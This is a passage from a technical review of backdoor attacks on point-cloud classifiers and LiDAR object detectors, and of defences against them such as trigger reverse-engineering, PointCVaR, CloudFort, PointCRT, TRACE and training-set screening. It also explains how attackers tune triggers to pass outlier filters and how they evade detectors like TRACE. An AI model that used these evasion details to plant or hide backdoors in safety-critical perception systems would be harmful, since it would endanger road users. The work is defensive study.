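None of these operations changes intensity, so the intensity shift survives them. Ning and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the intensities in training and conclude that it doesn't stop the attack, but their figures are less clear-cut. On KITTI, the attack succeeded 83% to 84% of the time when the trigger shifted between 200 and 800 points, but only 33% of the time when it shifted all 1,024. This fits the pattern for rotation if the noise moved all the intensities of a cloud together. Training would then sometimes include clean clouds with the same uniform shift as the trigger, but never clean clouds in which only some points were brighter. A painted panel brightens only part of a car,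 and the noise defended poorly against such partial shifts.

### Triggers made to pass a filter

SOR scores each point by its average distance to its $k$ nearest neighbors, so an attacker only needs trigger points whose scores look normal. Xiang and colleagues therefore matched their cluster's spacing to the object's. They tested this trigger by applying DUP-Net's filter, with $k=2$, to every test object and deleting points whose scores were more than 1.1 standard deviations above or below the mean.

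Averaged over the seven ModelNet40 class pairs on PointNet, the filter cut the success rate of an untuned, evenly spaced sphere from 94.0% to 31.0%. The tuned random sphere's success rate fell only from 96.0% to 93.6%, and the tuned half-sphere's from 96.0% to 86.6%. On the KITTI objects, even the untuned sphere's success rate hardly fell. But the attacker needed more points with the filter in place. Fifteen were enough for a success rate above 80%, compared with five without it.

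Matching the spacing protects a cluster against a filter that uses only each point's few nearest neighbours. It should not help when $k$ exceeds the number of points in the cluster, as in the last row of the worked example, but none of these studies reports testing the tuned version this way. The attacker could respond by adding points, which on a road means using a bigger object.

Triggers that deform the object have to avoid creating outliers. MorphNet's clean-label attack lost nearly all of its success under a noise filter, probably because the points that carried its fine detail were off the surface. Smooth bending moves neighbouring points by similar amounts, so their spacing hardly changes. Feng and colleagues add a penalty on the largest distance between the altered cloud and the original, which discourages stray points. Statistical outlier removal (SOR) reduced their attack's success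 rate only from 98.0% to 97.4%.

Parsons and Li generate the shape of their trigger by optimisation, and they argue that an attacker can therefore also optimise it to get past a filter. More sophisticated filters may not solve the problem either. PointCVaR uses the classifier's gradients to find suspicious points, and Lan and colleagues describe it as excellent against random and adversarial noise but of limited use against backdoor triggers.

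A real object used as a trigger needs no tuning to survive statistical outlier removal (SOR). Xiang and colleagues point out that a sensor scans at a steady rate, so a ball next to a pedestrian returns points with about the same spacing as the pedestrian. SOR was designed to remove points that do not belong to any surface, and the ball's points lie on one.

### From one object to a whole scene

Every result in the table above comes from a single object, and the KITTI objects were already separate from their scenes. A sweep of about 100,000 points differs from a single object in ways that affect each operation.

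The best evidence for whole scenes concerns voxelization, because most of the detectors in the earlier attacks sort points into cells by default. The roof ball and the small painted sign still worked against them, and the triggers' success rates already include any damage from voxelization.

The damage is small because a ball 0.8 metres across spreads over several of VoxelNet's cells, and the limit of 35 points per cell rarely matters. Under the earlier assumptions about KITTI's sensor, a surface that fills one side of a cell returns about ten points at 20 metres and reaches 35 only within about 10 metres. The painted sign can fit inside one cell, but VoxelNet summarises a cell by taking the maximum of each feature, which lets a few unusually bright points stand out that averaging would dilute.

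Statistical outlier removal (SOR) is harder to transfer because it applies one threshold to the whole cloud. On a wall facing the sensor, the mean distance to the 30 nearest neighbours is about 9 centimetres at a range of 10 metres and nearly 50 centimetres at 50 metres. Most points are nearby and dominate the average that sets the threshold, so a strict threshold deletes distant surfaces first, including distant people.

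A pedestrian who returns about 100 points at 20 metres returns only 16 at 50. With $k=30$, half of each point's neighbours are then on the road or in the background, possibly metres away. Outlier removal therefore deletes a distant pedestrian for the same reason that it deletes a ten-point cluster from a chair. Parsons and Li also object that aggressive outlier removal or downsampling erodes the sparse returns from the pedestrians and cyclists whom their attack endangers.

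Raising $k$ makes this worse. An exercise ball standing alone at 20 metres returns about 60 points, so a filter needs a $k$ above 60 to isolate it. That filter would also isolate a pedestrian standing alone at about 26 metres or more, who returns fewer than 60 points. The ball is even harder to isolate on a car roof, because the car's points lie just below it.

Published clean-accuracy figures are weak evidence of how much filtering harms performance on clean inputs. Feng and colleagues report the same clean accuracy with and without statistical outlier removal (SOR), to two decimal places, for all five attacks, so they apparently did not filter the clean inputs. A threshold of half a standard deviation above the mean would delete roughly 30% of an ordinary object's points if the points' average distances to their neighbors followed a bell curve.

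A filter could adjust its threshold to the distance from the sensor and compare points at 50 metres only with others at that range. This would keep more pedestrians, but it would also keep the ball, because its returns are spaced like those of any other solid object at the same distance.

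## Can a backdoored point-cloud classifier be found out?

Filters and augmentation treat every point cloud alike, whether or not the model has a backdoor. A defender can also look for the backdoor itself, using evidence that depends on their role. A company that buys a finished classifier has only the model, an operator running one can inspect each incoming object, and a developer who trains one has the training set. Researchers have proposed point-cloud defences for all three, but they tested most of them only on triggers made of added clusters and balls.

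### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks Against Point Cloud Classifiers*, built a detector for the buyer of a finished model, aimed at the cluster attack they had published the same year. The buyer has the classifier and ten clean, correctly classified objects per class, but no training data and no clean network for comparison. The detector uses reverse engineering, a technique from image security, to search for the smallest change that moves a whole class of inputs into another class. That change should be smaller in a backdoored network than in a clean one, because the trigger is itself a small change that has this effect.

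For images, the change is a small patch or faint noise. For point clouds, Xiang and colleagues search for a location and add a single point there, since the cluster's shape hardly matters. For a source class $s$ and a target class $t$, the defender would like to solve

$$\min_{c}\ \sum_{X\in D_s} d(c,X)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{X\in D_s}\mathbb{1}\big[f(X\cup\{c\})=t\big]\ \ge\ \pi ,$$

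where $D_s$ is the defender's ten objects of class $s$, $d(c,X)$ is the distance from $c$ to the nearest point of the object, and $\pi$ is 0.9. In words, the defender wants the spot closest to the chairs where one extra point turns at least 90% of them into toilets. The attacker solved an easier version of this problem to place the trigger.

The count of flipped objects has no useful gradient, and for many pairs of classes no such spot exists anywhere near the object. Xiang and colleagues therefore run one search per source class and accept any wrong answer. They minimise

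$$\ell(c)=\sum_{X\in D_s}\Big[h(s\mid X\cup\{c\})-\max_{k\ne s}h(k\mid X\cup\{c\})\Big]+\lambda\sum_{X\in D_s}d(c,X),$$

with $h$ the network's raw score for a class. The first sum falls as some other class overtakes the correct one, and the second keeps the point close to the object. The program multiplies $\lambda$ by 1.5 whenever the point flips enough objects and divides it by 1.5 when it doesn't. It takes 3,000 steps from each of ten random starts. The ten objects then vote, and the wrong class that most of them receive becomes the suspected target. ModelNet40 needs 40 such searches, compared with 1,560 for every pair of classes.

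A short distance is not enough to prove a backdoor. Some classes resemble each other so closely that a point in the right spot tips most objects of one into the other, even in a network that nobody has attacked. Xiang and colleagues call this an intrinsic backdoor and use two differences to recognise it. The spot usually lies close to objects of the target class as well. Similar classes also tend to have several such spots, so each object has its own nearest one, while a planted trigger has a single location for all of them. The detection statistic combines both with the distance:

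$$r(s)=w(s)\,\frac{r_t(s)}{r_s(s)}.$$

$r_s$ is the average distance from the spot to the source objects, and $r_t$ is the average distance to objects of the suspected target class. To get $w$, the defender repeats the search for each object separately and measures how closely the directions of those spots match that of the shared spot, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, a planted trigger might have $r_s=0.2$, $r_t=0.5$ and $w=0.9$, which gives 2.25. Two similar classes might have $r_s=0.2$, $r_t=0.2$ and $w=0.4$, which gives 0.4. A pair with no shortcut might have both distances at 0.8 and $w=0.5$, which gives 0.5.

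The defender then asks whether the largest $r$ is too large to be chance. One backdoor often spills over to other source classes, so the defender sets aside every class that voted for the same target, fits a gamma distribution $G$ to the rest and computes

$$p=1-G(r_{\max})^{K-J},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $J$ the number set aside. If 38 classes remain, a value that one class in a thousand would exceed by chance gives $p=0.037$, which is just under the usual limit of 0.05. One in five hundred gives 0.073 and no alarm.

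Xiang and colleagues tested nine backdoored classifiers (seven PointNets, one PointNet++ and one DGCNN) and nine clean ones trained with the same configurations. The table shows how many of their p-values were below 0.05 for the full statistic and for simpler versions of it.

| Statistic | Backdoored models flagged (of 9) | Clean models flagged (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| $1/r_s$ (distance only) | 7 | 4 |
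| $r_t/r_s$ | 6 | 2 |
| $w/r_s$ | 8 | 4 |
| $w\,r_t/r_s$ (full) | 8 | 0 |

The full statistic also identified the correct target class in all eight detections, and its one miss had a p-value of 0.054. It raised no false alarms on the nine clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 28%. The choice of statistic has not been confirmed on any other networks.

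The test also suits one kind of backdoor, in which the trigger changes the label of a single source class. PointBA's ball makes objects of any class come out as the target. If the search found the ball's location for all 39 other classes, the procedure would set all 39 aside and have only one value left to fit a distribution to. A defender could still get suspicious because every class voted for the same target, although the published test does not use that. Shan and colleagues' attack has four target classes, so setting aside the classes that voted for one target would leave the large values from the other three in the fitted distribution, and the largest value would then look normal.

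The search can only place a point, so it cannot recover a rotation, a bend or a shift in intensity. Xiang and colleagues tested only added clusters. A defender could find PointBA's rotation by searching over angles instead, because the rotation has only one unknown. Gao and colleagues' bending would be much harder to recover, because every object bends differently.

### Deleting the points with the most influence

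An operator who suspects the model, or simply doesn't trust the inputs, can try to strip the trigger from each object before classifying it. Li, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *PointCVaR*, led by the first author of the PointBA attack, use the classifier itself to decide which points to delete. They give each point $x_i$ a risk, the size of the gradient

$$r_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}\right\rVert ,$$

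where $S$ adds the classification loss to a measure of how unevenly the points are spaced. The full method computes this for the point's features in several layers of the network and averages the normalised results. Most points have a low risk and a few have a very high one. The name comes from conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, which investors use. The method chooses the deletions that make this average as small as possible, and in practice that means sorting the points and removing those at the top.

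Li and colleagues tried removing 8% of the points at once, and removing 5% in total over 20 rounds, recomputing the gradients each round. The second version deletes two or three points per round from a 1,024-point object. The table gives the share of triggered ModelNet40 objects that the networks classified correctly after a dirty-label attack with PointBA's ball trigger. PCT and GDANet are newer classifiers.

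| Network | No filter | Random sampling | SOR | PointCVaR, one pass | PointCVaR, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.1% | 4.7% | 85.7% |
| DGCNN | 4.1% | 61.4% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 88.6% |
| PCT | 4.1% | 80.7% | 55.0% | 83.6% | 87.7% |
| GDANet | 4.1% | 78.5% | 37.3% | 87.6% | 88.7% |

The 4.1% is probably the share of test objects that really belong to the target class, which would mean the unfiltered networks assigned every object to that class.

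PointNet needs the repeated rounds because only the points that supply the maximum of some feature strongly influence its output. If a cluster contains a point A and a near copy of it, the copy supplies no maximum while A is present, so its risk is close to zero. Once A is deleted, the copy supplies the maximum and keeps the backdoor active until another round removes it. With only five rounds, PointNet's accuracy was 35.8%.

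At these settings, accuracy on clean objects was 85% with 20 rounds and 88.5% with one pass. Accuracy on triggered objects was about the same, so almost none of the backdoor remained. The defence was weaker against PointBA's clean-label version, raising PointNet's accuracy from 39.2% to 78.3% on ModelNet40 and from 34.7% to 75.4% on ShapeNet. Both results are below the paper's claim of more than 80% for backdoor attacks across all models and datasets.

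Lan and colleagues rate PointCVaR poorly as a backdoor defence but report no test of their own. Their view fits the single pass on PointNet but none of the other results in the table.

A more serious limit is that the method's 20 rounds remove only 5% of an object's points. This matches the largest share that PointBA's ball replaces. But a pedestrian with an exercise ball at 20 metres returns about 160 points, 60 of them from the ball, so deleting 5% would remove eight points and leave most of the ball. Deleting points also does not help against a deformation, because a chair turned by 10 degrees is still turned after it loses 5% of its points.

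### Leaving out one block of space at a time

Lan and colleagues' CloudFort removes the trigger without using gradients. It divides space into eight blocks, deletes one block at a time, and classifies the remaining points. The full version does this with four grids, one upright and three each turned 45 degrees about a different axis, which gives 32 partial clouds.

If the trigger fits inside one block of every grid, 28 of the partial clouds still contain it and four do not. A majority vote would therefore return the attacker's class, so Lan and colleagues use a different rule:

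1. Count the grids in which the eight partial clouds received more than one label ($\gamma$), and the number of different labels overall ($\delta$).
2. Report a trigger if $\gamma=3$ and $\delta<4$, or if $\gamma=4$ and $\delta<5$. A larger number of labels suggests that the deletions removed important parts of the object.
3. Without a trigger, return the network's label for the whole object. With one, return the label whose count is closest to four.

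On the seven pairs of classes where CloudFort worked, the networks classified 75% to 100% of triggered objects correctly. Their accuracy on clean objects was 78.9% to 84.8%. Lan and colleagues describe this as no significant loss, but Xiang and colleagues' unpoisoned networks scored 88.5% to 91.5% on the same dataset, which suggests a loss of 6 to 13 points. The third step probably causes much of this loss, because when a clean object sets off the alarm, most of the 32 votes usually go to its correct label and the rule picks a different one.

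A simplified version with one grid protected the networks about as well, keeping attack success between 0% and 15%, but its clean accuracy fell as low as 72.1%. The extra grids therefore mainly reduce false alarms.

The grid angles could be a weakness. When a grid turns 45 degrees about one axis, one of its cutting planes passes through the diagonal of the cube. PointBA's ball sits near a corner. If its centre is on the diagonal, each of the three turned grids cuts it in half, and deleting either block leaves half the ball. Only the upright grid has a block whose deletion removes the whole ball, and a change of label in one grid is not enough for detection. Lan and colleagues tested only clusters at locations optimised for one source class. Choosing the angles at random for every object might fix this.

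On the eighth pair, car to plant, CloudFort failed on all three networks. The attack still succeeded 76% of the time on PointNet++ and 63% on DGCNN. Lan and colleagues attribute the failure to the similarity of the two classes in PointNet's features. They tested two more targets for the car on PointNet, and the attack succeeded 6% of the time for flower pot and 18% for bathtub. But their evidence for the similarity is a two-dimensional plot in which one car lies among the plants. They did not check whether the car-to-plant trigger happened to lie on a boundary between blocks, which would also explain the failure.

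Lan and colleagues contrast their method with PointGuard, which classifies many random subsamples of an object and takes a majority vote. If each subsample has 16 points, about 85% of them contain no point of a ten-point trigger in a cloud of 1,000, so the true class should win. If the trigger is a ball with 5% of the points, only 44% of the subsamples miss it, and the true class could lose. They reject PointGuard because it often loses too much accuracy on clean objects.

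### Corrupting the input and watching the label

*PointCRT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests how well an object's label survives corruption, without trying to locate the trigger. It corrupts the object in several ways, such as adding noise, at increasing severity, and records the lowest level of each corruption at which the network's label changes. Together, these levels form the object's corruption robustness score. A clean chair might lose its label at level 3 of one corruption and level 4 of another, while a chair with a trigger ball stays a "toilet" through every level of both. Clean objects' scores look much the same whichever backdoor a network contains, so a second, small classifier can learn to recognise abnormal scores.

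The method uses only the labels the network outputs, so an operator can run it without access to the network's internals. But it needs some clean objects for reference, which Lan and colleagues criticize, and it has to classify many damaged copies of every input. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the idea to images.

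Hu and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen triggered object looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. *PointCRT* reports an average AUC above 0.934 and an F1 score, which combines missed triggers and false alarms, above 0.864. Its tests cover several kinds of trigger, and later results show that detection depends heavily on the kind. The figures below are from *Backdoor Attack Detection on 3D Point Cloud* on Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results. They date from March 2025 and probably come from Feng and colleagues, who compared the same five attacks.

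| Trigger | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball (PointBA-I) | 0.975 | 0.959 |
| Local bending (IRBA) | 0.958 | 0.940 |
| Spectral change to the whole object | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Spectral change to selected patches (Feng and colleagues) | 0.879 | 0.878 |
| 10-degree rotation (PointBA-O) | 0.778 | 0.729 |

PointCRT detects bending triggers, which a search for added points cannot, but does poorly on plain rotation. Ning and colleagues point out that the method relies on a trigger that keeps working as the object is increasingly corrupted. A small rotation may stop working. In a network with a rotation backdoor, the corruptions may also rotate clean objects enough to set off the backdoor. If one of them turns a clean chair by about 10 degrees, the network calls it a toilet, so clean and triggered objects both change labels early.

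Even the result for the ball would be hard to use in traffic. An F1 score of 0.96 on an evenly mixed test set corresponds to catching about 96% of triggered objects while flagging about 4% of clean ones. If one object in a thousand carried the trigger, only about 2% of the alarms would be real.

Feng and colleagues also describe cross-modal object restoration, a defence that rebuilds the point cloud using another kind of data. It should work even against triggers that don't add points, but the operator needs the other data for every object.

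### Screening the training set

A developer with the training data can look for the poisoned objects themselves. The two standard methods come from image classification, and both assume that a network represents poisoned objects differently from the clean ones that share their label. Activation clustering takes the network's internal features for all objects labelled "toilet", splits them into two groups and asks whether the split is suspiciously clean or one group suspiciously small. Spectral signatures look for the direction $v$ in which the class's features vary most and score each object by

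$$\tau_i=\big((\phi(x_i)-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2,$$

with $\phi(x_i)$ its features and $\mu$ the class average. The developer deletes the objects with the highest scores and trains again.

Xiang and colleagues state that both methods fail against their cluster attack. One likely reason is that the attack adds only 15 poisoned objects to a class, while an average ModelNet40 class has about 250 objects. A class such as lamps already contains several distinct shapes, so the largest split in its features may separate floor lamps from desk lamps rather than poisoned objects from clean ones.

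With heavier poisoning, spectral signatures would delete the clean objects first. PointBA poisons about 490 objects, which would make up roughly two-thirds of an average-sized target class. The class average would then lie closer to the poisoned objects than to the clean ones, so the real toilets would get the higher scores. Activation clustering may still be useful against IRBA, because its bent objects formed their own cluster in Gao and colleagues' plots.

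Clean-label attacks can put fewer poisoned samples in each class. At a poisoning rate of 1%, PointNCBW alters about 98 objects across 39 classes, or two or three per class, too few to form a visible group.

A developer also can't rely on the usual way to find wrong labels, which is to train a network on part of the data and compare its predictions with the labels on the rest. With one-tenth held out, the other nine-tenths would still contain 13 or 14 of the cluster attack's 15 poisoned objects, and as few as eight can plant that backdoor. The trained network would have the backdoor, so its predictions would match most of the false labels in the held-out part. The developer has to train the checking network on data that the attacker couldn't alter.

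### Training the backdoor out

The owner of a backdoored model can try to repair it by training it further on clean data. This alone has little effect on the backdoor, because clean objects don't contain the trigger. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) therefore guides the training with Fisher information, a measure of how strongly small changes in a network's weights affect its output. For point clouds, the procedure trains the model for 20 more epochs on 400 clean objects, which would be about 4% of ModelNet40's training set. The amount of clean data matters, since on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, using less than 5% seemed to reduce accuracy on clean images.

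If a reverse-engineering search succeeds, the owner could repair the model more directly by adding a point at the recovered location to clean chairs, keeping the label "chair" and continuing training. This would teach the network that the added point does not change the class. Lan and colleagues criticize reverse engineering because a flagged model still gives wrong answers until somebody removes the poisoned data and retrains it. The ten clean objects per class that the search already requires might be enough for the shorter repair, but Xiang and colleagues only address detection.

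## Which defences carry over to driving detectors?

Most classifier defences alter an object and check whether its label changes. A driving detector returns a varying number of boxes per scene, and in a disappearance attack the only symptom is a missing box. As of October 2026, no published study seems to have tested a dedicated backdoor defence on a LiDAR detector. The 2022 roof-object study briefly tried changing the training data, which is the only countermeasure with a measured effect.

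### What breaks when the output is a list of boxes

The search that detected backdoored classifiers looks for a point that turns most objects of one class into another, then takes a vote among those objects to identify the suspected target class. The vote does not work when a trigger makes cars disappear, because a missed car is not assigned a wrong class. A defender could search for the smallest roof object that makes most cars disappear, but such objects also exist for clean detectors. The shape that Tu and colleagues optimised hid 77% of cars from an unpoisoned PIXOR. The classifier test could distinguish planted triggers from natural weaknesses partly by their distance to the target class, which cannot be measured when cars disappear.

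In a whole driving scene, deleting suspicious points could also remove the cars a detector needs to find. PointCVaR removes the 5% of points with the most influence on the output. In a KITTI sweep of 120,000 points, that would be 6,000 points, while a third of the cars have fewer than 50 points each. The most influential points probably include those on the cars.

CloudFort, which deletes one block of space at a time, has a similar problem because a block of a street can contain several cars. A car that appears after a deletion would be a more useful sign of a trigger, since removing points from a clean scene should seldom add a car. That test is slow, however, because isolating a ball on a car's roof requires blocks about a metre wide, and an area of 70 by 80 metres has 5,600 of them. At 62 scenes a second, PointPillars would need about 90 seconds to check one sweep.

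### Training with harmless roof objects

Zhang and colleagues added as many training frames as the attacker had poisoned. In the added frames, every vehicle had a correct bounding box and an object on its roof. The objects were spheres, cylinders and cuboids in equal proportions, with random sizes and positions. When the trigger was a cargo bag, which is roughly a cuboid, this defence cut the attack's success rate from 94% to 77%. Using only cuboids, in three random sizes, cut it to 72%.

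They explain the modest gain by the defender's ignorance of the trigger. If the harmless objects differ from the trigger in shape, size or position, the network can learn both lessons. A short calculation supports this. Suppose the network could not distinguish the harmless objects from the trigger. If $a$ cars with roof objects have boxes and $b$ do not, the cross-entropy loss on them is smallest at a confidence of

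$$s=\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

The attack puts the trigger on two-thirds of the vehicles in a poisoned frame, so with equal numbers of similar frames $s=1/(1+2/3)=0.6$. A system that keeps boxes above 0.5 would then find most of these cars. But the attack hid at least 72% of them, so the network must have learned to tell the bag from the other objects. The bag had a fixed size and always sat at the attacker's chosen position, and few of the random objects came close to matching both.

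The attack may have succeeded less often because the defended detector got better at finding cars with objects on the roof, not because the backdoor weakened. In Tu and colleagues' experiment, everyday roof objects hid 14% to 27% of cars from a clean PIXOR, and training on cars with roof objects should reduce such misses. The improvements of 17 and 22 points are about that size. To separate the two effects, the researchers who tested the defence would have had to train two more detectors without poison, one with the harmless frames and one without, and test both on cars carrying the bag. They also report no clean recall for the defended detector.

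A developer can generate any number of harmless frames, but Zhang and colleagues tried only one ratio of harmless to poisoned frames. At three to one, $s$ rises to 0.82. Covering the likely positions and sizes densely probably matters more than adding frames, which would help little if the network can still pick out the trigger. Such training might also force the attacker to place the object more precisely. In the undefended tests, the bag still worked when the researchers moved it 10 centimetres, but they did not repeat that test on the defended detector.

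The same idea would need different objects for other triggers. Against a painted sign, the developer could add bright panels to rear windows and keep the boxes correct. In *MOBA*, the researchers trained their detectors with random transformations, point sampling and regularisation (techniques that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely), and the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They report no run without these measures, so it is unclear whether they weakened the attack. The paper does not describe any of the measures as adding bright panels, and it calls for defences that take materials into account.

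### The argument that existing defences will fail

Parsons and Li argue that standard defences should fail against *MIRAGE*, the attack that makes detectors report pedestrians and cyclists as cars, but they acknowledge that they tested none of these defences. Some of their premises are stronger than others.

Reviewing the annotations would not expose the poisoned cars, because each has the box a careful annotator would draw. Someone looking at the point cloud itself might well notice the trigger, which is a ball two metres wide with 1,000 points.

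They also argue that methods such as activation clustering, which look for unusual feature vectors, would miss the trigger because a vector that summarises a whole scene or a whole car mixes it with many harmless points. That is plausible for a scene, but for a single car it conflicts with their own explanation that the ball works because its dense points saturate the detector's features. Many KITTI cars have far fewer points than the ball.

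Nobody has settled what the screening methods should cluster when the number of boxes varies. During training, though, the developer already has the labelled boxes and could average the network's features inside each one. Zhang and colleagues used such an average over a car's region to design their attack. The harder problem is that poisoned objects can be rare. *MIRAGE* poisons only 16 cars, less than 0.5% of those in the training set, and the screening methods already failed on classifiers in which the poisoned objects made up roughly 6% of a class.

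Parsons and Li then consider detecting the trigger by its brightness. They expect a physical version to use reflectors that push the intensity reading to its maximum, so a curator could flag compact, very bright clusters on cars. They object that road signs throughout KITTI produce equally bright returns, which would cause too many false alarms. But road signs seldom stand inside a car's labelled box, so searching only those boxes would avoid nearly all of them. Number plates and rear reflectors could still cause false alarms, though they are much smaller than the ball. Nobody has counted the false alarms such a search would produce. The trigger in the experiments also had random intensities between 0.5 and 1, so its success did not depend on uniformly saturated returns.

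One defence at the time of use is to clean each sweep before detection, but filters strong enough to remove *MIRAGE*'s trigger ball also erode the few returns from distant pedestrians. In a survey of attacks on 3D detectors, rotating the input was on average the most effective simple transformation, though such transformations gave little protection once the attacker knew about them. Rotation seems a poor defence against *MIRAGE* in any case, because a ball looks much the same when rotated.

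Finally, they set aside searches for a trigger inside the finished model, because a detector has no single output class and the space of possible 3D objects is huge. This is a good objection for disappearance attacks but a weaker one for *MIRAGE*, which has a target class and whose attacker found the ball by running such a search on a surrogate. A defender could run a similar search on the suspect model or on a copy that is easier to optimise. ODSCAN and Django already reconstruct triggers for image detectors, although they need the model's weights and training data.

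### A run-time check for image detectors

Zhang, Wang and colleagues offer the most developed alternative that needs no access to the model's internals. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models*, present TRACE, which examines each image before the system trusts the detections. It looks for two kinds of odd behaviour:

- A trigger that creates a false object keeps nearly the same confidence when the program blends other backgrounds into the image, while the confidence of real objects fluctuates.
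- A trigger that hides objects weakens detection around it. The program pastes a stop sign, which detectors recognise almost anywhere, at many positions. Near the trigger the sign's confidence drops sharply, and it recovers when the sign covers the trigger. Hidden objects may also reappear at that moment.

Let $V_B$ be the variance of confidence across backgrounds, taking the lowest value among the detected objects, and $V_F$ the variance of the changes caused by the pasted sign. The suspicion score is

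$$\mathrm{Trace}(x)=\sigma(V_F)-\sigma(V_B),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes each value into the range from 0 to 1. The program flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold.

The table gives the AUC for attacks that make objects disappear on MS-COCO, a large set of everyday photographs. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. YOLOv5, DETR and Faster R-CNN are image detectors of different designs.

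| Run-time check | YOLOv5 | DETR | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.880 | 0.857 | 0.856 |
| Detector Cleanse, designed for detectors | 0.692 | 0.679 | 0.606 |
| TeCo, from classification | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.624 |
| STRIP, from classification | 0.503 | 0.536 | 0.546 |
| SCALE-UP, from classification | 0.463 | 0.549 | 0.469 |

TeCo, a corruption check that Liu and colleagues built for image classifiers, outperformed earlier methods there but gave weak results on detectors. It is the image counterpart of PointCRT, so PointCRT may also perform poorly on driving scenes. Detector Cleanse mixes clean features into each detected object and measures how uncertain the prediction becomes. According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, it assumes that the defender knows the details of the attack.

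TRACE is less effective against an attacker who trains the model to behave consistently under TRACE's tests. In one setting for the disappearance attack, its AUC fell to 0.576 while the attack still succeeded 75% of the time. In another setting, with less weight on the evasion term, the AUC was 0.851 and the attack succeeded 89% of the time. Evading TRACE therefore lowers the attack's success rate, but 75% would satisfy many attackers. This evasion requires control of the training loss, which an employee of a training service might have but a data contributor would not.

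TRACE is difficult to adapt to LiDAR. A program cannot blend 15% of another background into a point cloud, because the added points would be new surfaces. The pasted stop sign carries over more easily, since the program could insert a dense, easily recognised car at different places instead. But the roof trigger seems to hide only the car that carries it, as in the road test with a passing car, so the inserted car might reveal nothing unusual until it overlapped the hidden one.

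The published settings also require about 80 runs of the detector per image, 30 for backgrounds and 50 for the sign. PointPillars would need 1.3 seconds for that, but a LiDAR turning ten times a second produces a new sweep every 0.1 seconds. A LiDAR version would have to detect hidden cars with far fewer runs, without raising alarms on cars that are merely distant or partly blocked.

### Removing the object before detection

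Another candidate defence was designed against physical objects that fool clean detectors. *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that runs between the sensor and the detector. A generative model, which produces points instead of labels, estimates the surface of the vehicle in a suspicious region. The program uses that surface to find nearby points that belong to an added object, and removes them. It does not need to know the number, shape, size or position of the objects. The team includes four of the researchers who published the roof-object backdoor in 2022.

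The method suits that backdoor because the ball's points lie above the car's normal surface, and the program works without any information about the detector. The researchers report high detection rates and little delay in simulation and on a real sensor, but they designed the defence for attacks on clean models and do not mention poisoned ones. Incomplete cleaning could be less effective against a backdoored detector. An adversarial shape may stop working when it loses some of its points, but five points were enough to trigger some backdoored classifiers. At 20 metres the exercise ball returns about 60 points, so a program that removed 90% of them would leave six. The defence should therefore be judged by how often the poisoned detector finds the car after cleaning, at each distance.

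The reported detection rate covers only attacked frames and is the share in which the defence finds the hidden vehicle. Use on the road would also require evidence that the method rarely causes a bush or a wall to be detected as a car and does not erase real objects beside a car, such as a cyclist.

A defence that removes triggers by comparing shapes would probably do little against the painted sign, because the sign is a flat panel that lies almost on the surface of the car's rear window and works through brightness. The trigger in *MIRAGE* sits on a pedestrian or cyclist, so the defence would need an estimate of the person's surface, and a backpack or child seat is a normal departure from that surface.

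### Checks on the data before training

Deleted boxes are easy to see once someone opens a poisoned frame, and a developer doesn't have to open every frame to find one. If a share $\rho$ of the frames is poisoned, the chance that a random sample of $n$ frames contains at least one is

$$1-(1-\rho)^n .$$

| Attack | Share of frames altered | Frames to open for a 95% chance of including one | What a reviewer would have to notice |
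|---|---|---|---|
| Roof object, boxes deleted | 14% | 20 | Most vehicles have no box |
| Roof object, boxes deleted | 2% | 149 | Most vehicles have no box |
| Roof object on fake vehicles | 14% | 20 | Car-like clutter without a box |
| Painted sign, boxes shrunk | 15% | 19 | A box too small for its car |
| *MIRAGE* | 0.5% | about 600 | A dense ball on a correctly labelled car |

A few hours of checking could therefore expose the attacks that delete or shrink boxes. Checking would work less well against the other two, as the last column shows. Survey participants usually missed the fake vehicles, and a reviewer who checks only boxes would pass every *MIRAGE* frame.

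A second annotator is most useful when they draw boxes without seeing the first set, because deleted and shrunken boxes then show up as disagreements. Annotators will also disagree about distant cars with only a handful of points, even when nobody has tampered with the labels, so the developer should look first at disagreements over nearby cars with many points. A program can find some shrunken boxes by checking for returns just outside them. If a box covers only half of a car's length, about half of the car's returns may lie outside it. For cars with no box, a detector trained on trusted data can stand in for the second annotator.

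The points in a digital trigger can reveal it. The copies of each point in *MIRAGE*'s ball lie about a millimetre apart. Under the earlier assumptions about KITTI's sensor, neighbouring readings at 20 metres are at least 6 centimetres apart, so a single sweep could not produce these copies. All the points in *MOBA*'s simulated sign have the same intensity, which is rare in real returns. Checking spacing and intensity needs little computation, but an attacker can avoid both checks. Zhang and colleagues already compute where the laser beams would strike their object, and *MOBA*'s sign worked nearly as well on the fusion model with random intensities. A real object placed beside a road would pass both checks because a real sensor records it.

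Provenance, the record of where each frame came from, makes the sampling more efficient. An attacker who supplies 2% of a dataset's frames may have altered most of them. If half are poisoned, a random sample of five frames from that contributor has a 97% chance of including a poisoned one. Provenance also lets a developer compare how often each contributor leaves vehicles without boxes and, if a problem appears later, remove one contributor's frames and retrain.

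The attacker in *MOBA* alters existing scenes and releases the modified copy. Users of a public dataset could detect such a copy by comparing its files' checksums (short codes computed from their contents) with those of the original release, unless the original publisher was the attacker.

None of this stops someone who leaves an object where a company's own vehicles will record it, because the company is then the contributor. Location records may still help. An object on one parked car would appear in many frames from the same street, and a developer could limit how many frames each place contributes. An attacker could respond by spreading objects over more cars and streets, which may not take much work if only 16 frames need to be poisoned.

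## Does adding a camera limit the attack?

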